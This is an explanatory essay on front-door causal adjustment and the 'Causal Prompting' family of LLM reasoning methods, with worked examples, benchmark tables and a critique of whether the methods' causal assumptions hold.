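Suppose human loan officers coach half of the applicants on their paperwork. They approve 58% of the coached applicants and 22% of the others. But they mostly coach people they like, whom they also tend to approve, and nobody recorded whom they liked. The bank does know who handed in a complete file: 80% of coached applicants and 20% of the rest. These are the approval rates:

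| | Incomplete file | Complete file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not coached | 18% | 38% |
| Coached | 42% | 62% |

If $X$ is coaching, $M$ is the state of the file and $Y$ is the decision, Pearl's formula is

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\, P(x')$$

$P(m \mid x)$ is how often coaching status $x$ leads to file state $m$. $P(y \mid m, x')$ is an approval rate from the table, and $P(x')$ is the share of applicants with coaching status $x'$, which is one half here. The inner sum estimates the file's effect on the decision. It averages over coached and uncoached applicants because coaching status is related to being liked.

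For complete files, the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.50, and for incomplete files it is 0.30. Officers would approve 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 46% if they coached everyone, and 34% if they coached nobody. Coaching therefore raises the approval rate by 12 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison gives 36.

This is correct under the rule used to invent the figures. Officers like half of the applicants, and coach 80% of those they like and 20% of the others. The approval rate is 10%, plus 20 points if the file is complete and 40 if the officer likes the applicant. Coaching makes complete files 60 points more common, so it raises the approval rate by 60% of 20 points, or 12 points.

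The formula requires three conditions:

1. The mediator intercepts every path from the treatment to the outcome.
2. Nothing hidden influences both the treatment and the mediator.
3. Once the treatment is accounted for, nothing hidden confounds the mediator and the outcome.

If coaching also raised approvals by 10 points directly, its true effect would be 22 points, but the formula would still give 12. According to *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025), this result can still represent an indirect effect under a different assumption. The paper also reports that researchers have given the method little attention, mainly because they fear its conditions are too restrictive.

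### Causal Prompting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Prompting*, treat the whole prompt as the cause, including the question and a few worked examples. The hidden factor is bias from the model's training text, which they assume influences both the prompt and the answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 40 chains of thought for the question.
2. Convert each chain into a list of numbers with a separate, smaller language model, and sort the chains into eight clusters of similar ones.
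3. Take the chain nearest the centre of each cluster as its representative. The cluster's share of the 40 chains is its weight, which estimates $P(m \mid x)$.
4. For each representative, find training questions on which the model made similar mistakes. Show the model the wrong and the correct reasoning for these, and have it improve the representative chain and answer, ten times.
5. Multiply each answer's share of the ten by the cluster's weight, add up over clusters, and choose the answer with the highest total.

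In one example, a merchant can buy jewellery for \$5,000, which will rise by 2.5%, or gadgets for \$8,000, which will rise by 1.2%. The jewellery yields the larger profit, \$125 against \$96. Of the 40 chains, 19 ended in 96 and 18 in 125, so an ordinary vote gives the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gives 125 a total of 0.755 and 96 a total of 0.173.

Most of that reversal happened before the model revised anything. The six representatives that answered 125 already had a combined weight of 0.825. If the clusters contain the same 40 chains as the vote, at least 12 chains that answered 96 were in clusters represented by a chain that answered 125. The clustering grouped chains with different answers, and most of the representatives happened to be right.

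Zhang and colleagues tested three models that are now old, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on seven datasets. The datasets covered mathematics (GSM8K and the algebra part of MATH), questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA and MuSiQue), sentiment, logical inference and fact checking. Causal Prompting beat a vote over 40 chains in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, by 2.4 to 17.3 points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3 on four of the datasets. The last column gives the results of a plain majority vote over the 80 revised answers.

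| Dataset | One chain | Vote over 40 chains | Causal Prompting | Without the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 81.4 |
| MATH (algebra) | 40.4 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 45.1 |
| HotpotQA | 48.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| MuSiQue | 38.9 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

Some of the other gains are less certain. The method can skip the revision when the first vote is decisive enough, and the published scores use the best threshold for each model and dataset. The study describes only training and test sets, so the researchers may have chosen the thresholds on the test questions, which would inflate the scores. For the results in the table, the best choice was to revise every answer. On the sentiment, inference and fact-checking tasks, revising every answer lowered accuracy considerably. The researchers explain that the wrong and correct examples usually had opposite labels, so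 the model learned to reverse answers that were already right.

### Implicit sentiment

*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same procedure to reviews that express an opinion without emotional words, such as "The wait time was endless". Its version, CAPITAL, samples 20 chains in which the model identifies what the review is about, infers the opinion and then labels it. CAPITAL revises each representative chain five times.

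The table compares F1 scores on implicit reviews for CAPITAL and an ordinary vote. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| Model | Restaurants, vote | Restaurants, CAPITAL | Laptops, vote | Laptops, CAPITAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.7 | 62.4 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 variant, 253B | 67.8 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8 | 67.6 | 52.2 | 65.5 |

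CAPITAL also did better on reviews altered to mislead the model. With the Llama 3 variant, it scored 90.2 on altered restaurant reviews, compared with 81.7 for the vote. This suggests the procedure makes a model less sensitive to misleading cues, whether or not it works for the reason given.

### How much voting alone would achieve

Most of Causal Prompting's advantage over a single chain of thought on the two mathematics sets comes from voting. For Llama 3, an ordinary vote achieves about 60% of the improvement on GSM8K and 73% on MATH, compared with 40% on HotpotQA and 27% on MuSiQue.

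More computation probably doesn't fully explain the remaining gain. Causal Prompting needs up to 120 responses per question instead of 40, but Zhang and colleagues report that it also does better than votes over as many as 100 chains when both use the same amount of computation. However, the revision step gives the model examples of similar mistakes with their corrections, which the ordinary vote lacks.

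In the last column of the Llama 3 table, the method without its causal weights does no better than an ordinary vote on three of the four datasets. This does not show that the causal weights produce the gain, because removing them makes a cluster with one chain count as much as one with fifteen. The weights only restore information about how often the model reasons in each way, which an ordinary vote already uses. A fairer comparison would revise all 40 chains with the same kind of examples and then count the answers.

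In the sentiment study, an unweighted vote over revised answers does much better. Across all reviews, explicit and implicit, the Llama 3 variant had these scores:

| Method | Restaurants | Laptops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary vote | 90.7 | 79.1 |
| Unweighted vote over revised answers | 92.4 | 85.0 |
| CAPITAL | 94.6 | 87.1 |

The unweighted vote therefore achieves about 44% of CAPITAL's gain on restaurants and 74% on laptops. (The study's corresponding figures for implicit reviews can't be used, because the full method's scores there are identical to its scores on the altered reviews.)

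Other researchers found much smaller gains from Causal Prompting. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, tested it on four sets of questions with supporting text. Compared with voting, it raised the average share of exactly correct answers by 0.7 points for Llama 2, 1.6 for Llama 3 and 1.1 for GPT-3.5. For Llama 3, the average F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 50.2 to 48.9.

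*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger advantage for Causal Prompting on GSM8K. With Llama 3.1 8B, Causal Prompting scored 69.7% and voting scored 30.8%. But in the original study, voting scored 82.4% with a similar model of the same size. Voting in the new study also did worse than a single chain, which scored 38.1%, and this is unusual. The voting baseline may have had a problem with its prompts or with how the researchers extracted answers, so the 39-point gap is poor evidence for the causal method.

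### Whether the conditions hold

The first condition requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the chain of thought. The direct effects measured in the swapping experiments contradict this for many models and tasks, including GPT-3.5 on addition. Zhang and colleagues also undermine the condition when they say that the hidden factor may represent implicit reasoning that the model follows instead of its written chain. The model carries out that reasoning after reading the prompt, so it is a consequence of the prompt and therefore a second mediator. The formula would miss any effect that passes through it.

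The second condition is that no hidden factor influences both the prompt and the chain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training bias may affect the chain, but leave out that arrow to keep the graph simple. They argue that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step. In the merchant example, however, the model goes wrong during the reasoning, when it compares the total value of the goods instead of the profit. If training bias caused that mistake, it affected the chain.

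An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a professor's opinion has no effect on a model, but someone adds it to 80% of hard questions and 20% of easy ones, with equal numbers of each. The model's reasoning is hesitant on 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, and hesitant reasoning raises the error rate from 10% to 50%. The reasoning is then hesitant in 68% of runs with the opinion and 32% without it. The formula multiplies this difference of 0.36 by 0.40, giving an estimate that the opinion raises the error rate by about 14 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

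The third condition is the easiest to meet in principle, because the complete text of the chain has no hidden common cause with the answer once the prompt is fixed. But Causal Prompting replaces the complete text with a cluster, and chains in the same cluster can lead to different answers, as in the merchant example. The revision step also lets the model change the chain before it answers, so the method doesn't measure the effect of the original chain.

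The formula's inner sum is also a problem because it averages over prompts in proportion to how often they occur. Placing the merchant's reasoning after a different question would make no sense, so the method keeps the question and changes only the worked examples. It chooses the examples most likely to help. Choosing them at random would match the formula's average more closely, but it lowered Llama 3's accuracy on MATH from 62.8% to 53.0%.

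Researchers can sometimes test the front-door conditions in ordinary data. *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022) describes a test that uses an additional "anchor" variable. With a language model, researchers can test the first condition more directly through swapping experiments. Ren and colleagues simply state that the chain satisfies all three conditions.

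### Whether an assigned prompt can be confounded

In these experiments, the researcher chooses the prompt. The model's training bias doesn't influence that choice, so it can't confound the relationship between prompt and answer. This bias affects how the model responds, which makes it part of the prompt's effect. The model's weights are also the same in every run, and something that never varies can't create an association between prompts and answers.

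Ren and colleagues say that intervening on the prompt is impossible, but later say that it is feasible because they fully control what the prompt contains. The second statement is right, so the prompt has no confounding for their method to remove.

Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues treat the question as a constant and drop the sum over prompts. In the basic version of the formula, with a fixed prompt $x$, chains $r$ and answer $a$, this leaves

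$$\sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid r, x) = P(a \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is how often the model gives answer $a$ to that prompt, which is what an ordinary vote estimates. If a method based on this formula gives a different answer than the vote does, the difference must come from sampling error or from something the method adds, such as clustering the chains or showing the model corrected mistakes.

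Both studies also add a term for external knowledge, such as supporting passages. Zhao and colleagues change facts in those passages and have the model reason again. They then calculate the share of similar chains whose answer changes and call it the probability of the answer. This share may be a useful sign that the model is using the passages, but it is not the probability of any particular answer.

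Confounding is possible when people write the prompts and a researcher studies the records, as in the earlier example of the bank's loan officers. But the model can only respond to what is in its prompt, so the applicant's finances can affect its output only through the rest of the prompt. The researcher can record that text and adjust for it. The text probably also influences the chain of thought, which would violate the second condition if the researcher did not adjust for it.

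### Accuracy is not a causal estimate

Published benchmark results support the claim that Causal Prompting gives more correct answers than voting for several older models. But a benchmark can't show that the method estimates the effect of the prompt, because the answer key contains the right answers, not the answers that the prompt causes the model to give.

In the merchant example, the model answered 96 in 47.5% of runs and 125 in 45%. Since the researchers set the prompt, these shares already estimate $P(a \mid do(x))$, apart from sampling error. The method's figure of 0.755 for 125 leads to the correct answer but greatly overstates how often the model gives that answer to this prompt.

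To test the causal claim, a researcher could create records with known confounding by adding a professor's opinion mostly to hard questions, as in the invented case, and hiding the difficulty from the analysis. Front-door adjustment would then estimate the opinion's effect from the records and the saved chains. A second set of runs, with the opinion assigned by coin toss, would show the true effect for comparison. The four studies of language models instead evaluate their methods by how many answers are correct.
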